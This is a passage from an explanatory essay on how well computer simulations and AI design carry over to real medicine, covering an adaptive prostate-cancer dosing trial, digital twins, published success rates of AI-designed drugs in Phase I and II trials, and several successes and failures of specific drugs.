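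Simple simulations can still suggest a strategy. Jingsong Zhang, Robert Gatenby and colleagues at the Moffitt Cancer Center in Florida used a few equations to model the competition between drug-sensitive and drug-resistant cells in prostate cancer. Continuous treatment removes the sensitive cells and leaves the resistant ones without competitors. In their trial, doctors instead stopped the drug when a blood marker had fallen by half and restarted it when the marker returned to its original level. The median time before the cancer progressed was about 33 months for 17 men on this schedule and 14 months for 16 similar men on continuous treatment.

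The trial was small, and the men weren't randomly assigned to the two groups. The schedule delays the disease but doesn't cure it. Still, it transferred from a very crude simulation to real patients, probably in part because doctors adjusted the treatment to each man's measurements.

A simulation fitted to one patient and regularly updated with new measurements is often called a digital twin. Digital twins work best when they cover a single well-measured process. In 2008 the American drug regulator, the FDA, accepted a simulator with 300 virtual diabetes patients as a substitute for animal tests of programs that control insulin pumps. The simulator describes how food and insulin change blood sugar, but it doesn't model the heart, so it could not reveal that a new cancer drug causes heart damage.

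### AI-designed drugs in clinical trials

Clinical trials test the whole chain. In Phase I, doctors give a drug to a few people, mainly to see whether it is safe. In Phase II they look for a benefit in patients, and in Phase III they try to confirm it in a larger group.

Three analyses compare AI-designed drugs with ordinary ones. ProMarket reports figures from the Boston Consulting Group for about two dozen molecules, and BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* reports figures from the data company PitchBook. *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) summarises the most recent analysis, by the research firm IQVIA.

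| Analysis | Phase I, AI | Phase I, ordinary | Phase II, AI | Phase II, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston Consulting Group | 80–90% | about 50% | about 40% | about 40% |
| PitchBook | 80–90% | 40–65% | 40% | 29% |
| IQVIA | 75% | substantially lower | about the same as ordinary | not stated |

All three find an advantage in Phase I, but the numbers are small. PitchBook's Phase II figure comes from four successes in ten completed trials, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 12% to 74%, so it can't show whether AI helps. Whether 40% is an improvement also depends on which figure for ordinary drugs is right. IQVIA's comparison is fairer than the others because it uses small companies on both sides, though its sample is small too. In May 2026 IQVIA still had too few Phase III results to analyse.

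The comparison has other weaknesses. Companies decide which drugs enter trials and which continue, and a young company with one product may continue a trial that a large one would stop. There is also no agreed definition of an AI-designed drug. The FDA doesn't record whether a company used AI to discover a drug (IntuitionLabs, *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026*, 2026), so claims about the first approved AI-designed drug depend on the definition used.

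#### Bad molecules and bad targets

If the drug never reaches its target, or poisons the patient by binding to something else, the problem is the molecule. If it blocks the target as intended but the patient doesn't improve, the target was a poor choice. Doctors can sometimes tell these failures apart by taking tissue samples during the trial and measuring whether the drug has blocked the target protein.

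Most programmes in IQVIA's sample used AI to design a molecule, typically for a target that biologists already knew. Fewer used it to find the target. The Phase I advantage is therefore some evidence that AI helps to design safe molecules. The ordinary Phase II results are weak evidence of how well AI understands disease, because people had usually chosen the disease mechanism without AI.

Zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug, shows how well designing a drug in simulation can work when the drug targets the right protein. Chemists at Nimbus and Schrödinger designed it using physics-based simulations of binding. Another company's drug had already shown that blocking the same protein helps patients, so the molecule was the only part of the solution that had to carry over from simulation to reality. In December 2025, Takeda, which owns zasocitinib, announced that it had succeeded in two Phase III trials.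 Some lists of AI-designed drugs leave it out because its design relied more on physics than on machine learning.

Insilico Medicine's rentosertib is a harder test because AI helped choose both the target and the molecule. In a Phase II trial of 71 patients with scarring of the lungs, the amount of air they could breathe out rose by an average of 98 millilitres at the highest dose and fell by 20 on a placebo. This is encouraging, but only 18 patients received the highest dose, and the trial lasted 12 weeks.

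The failures that IntuitionLabs lists seem to have different causes. In 2023, BenevolentAI's eczema treatment, BEN-2293, proved safe but didn't relieve the disease. The company had used AI to choose the target, so this looks like a mistake about biology, although too little of the drug may have reached the right cells. Schrödinger stopped developing a leukaemia drug, SGR-2921, in 2025 after it contributed to two deaths. Accurate predictions of binding couldn't have ruled out this harm, since healthy cells may need the same protein as the cancer. Exscientia's DSP-1181, the first AI-designed drug to enter human trials, never got past Phase I, and its developers published too little for outsiders to tell why.

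### What people could carry over now

For many proteins, the team could let an AI choose the first few hundred molecules to test instead of physically screening a large library. The molecules should be varied, since the 23 CACHE teams show how easily different methods arrive at the same kind of molecule. Predictions about cells are good enough to suggest which experiments to do first. A simple tumour simulation can suggest a treatment schedule, as long as doctors measure the response and adjust the schedule. At each step, people take a candidate from the simulation for real-world testing, and none of these steps justifies giving an untested drug to patients outside staged trials.

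The team should also avoid combining the programs into a single score for the AI to maximise, because the search would exploit the least accurate program. Testing the molecules in a laboratory after each link prevents an error in one program from determining the outcome of the whole search.

The simulated patient in *AI, cure this fake person's fake cancer!* is much further away, because it would require at least a whole-brain emulation. In 2024 researchers completed a wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, some 600,000 times as many, and a wiring map alone doesn't specify how each neuron behaves. For some cancers, a simulated patient without an emulated brain would be enough, and would avoid most of the worry about simulated suffering, but the body is also hard to simulate. It has tens of trillions of cells of many types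 that constantly affect one another, while the virtual cells in the Arc contest each represent one kind of cell alone in a dish.

Progress in simulating single cells could be fast. Wang and colleagues' agents more than doubled their score in just over a month, for about $7,700, and most of the gain remained on cell lines the agents had never been scored on. Simulating a whole patient requires data that are much harder to get. Biologists can turn down 300 genes one at a time in a dish and record what happens, but they can't do that in a living person's liver.
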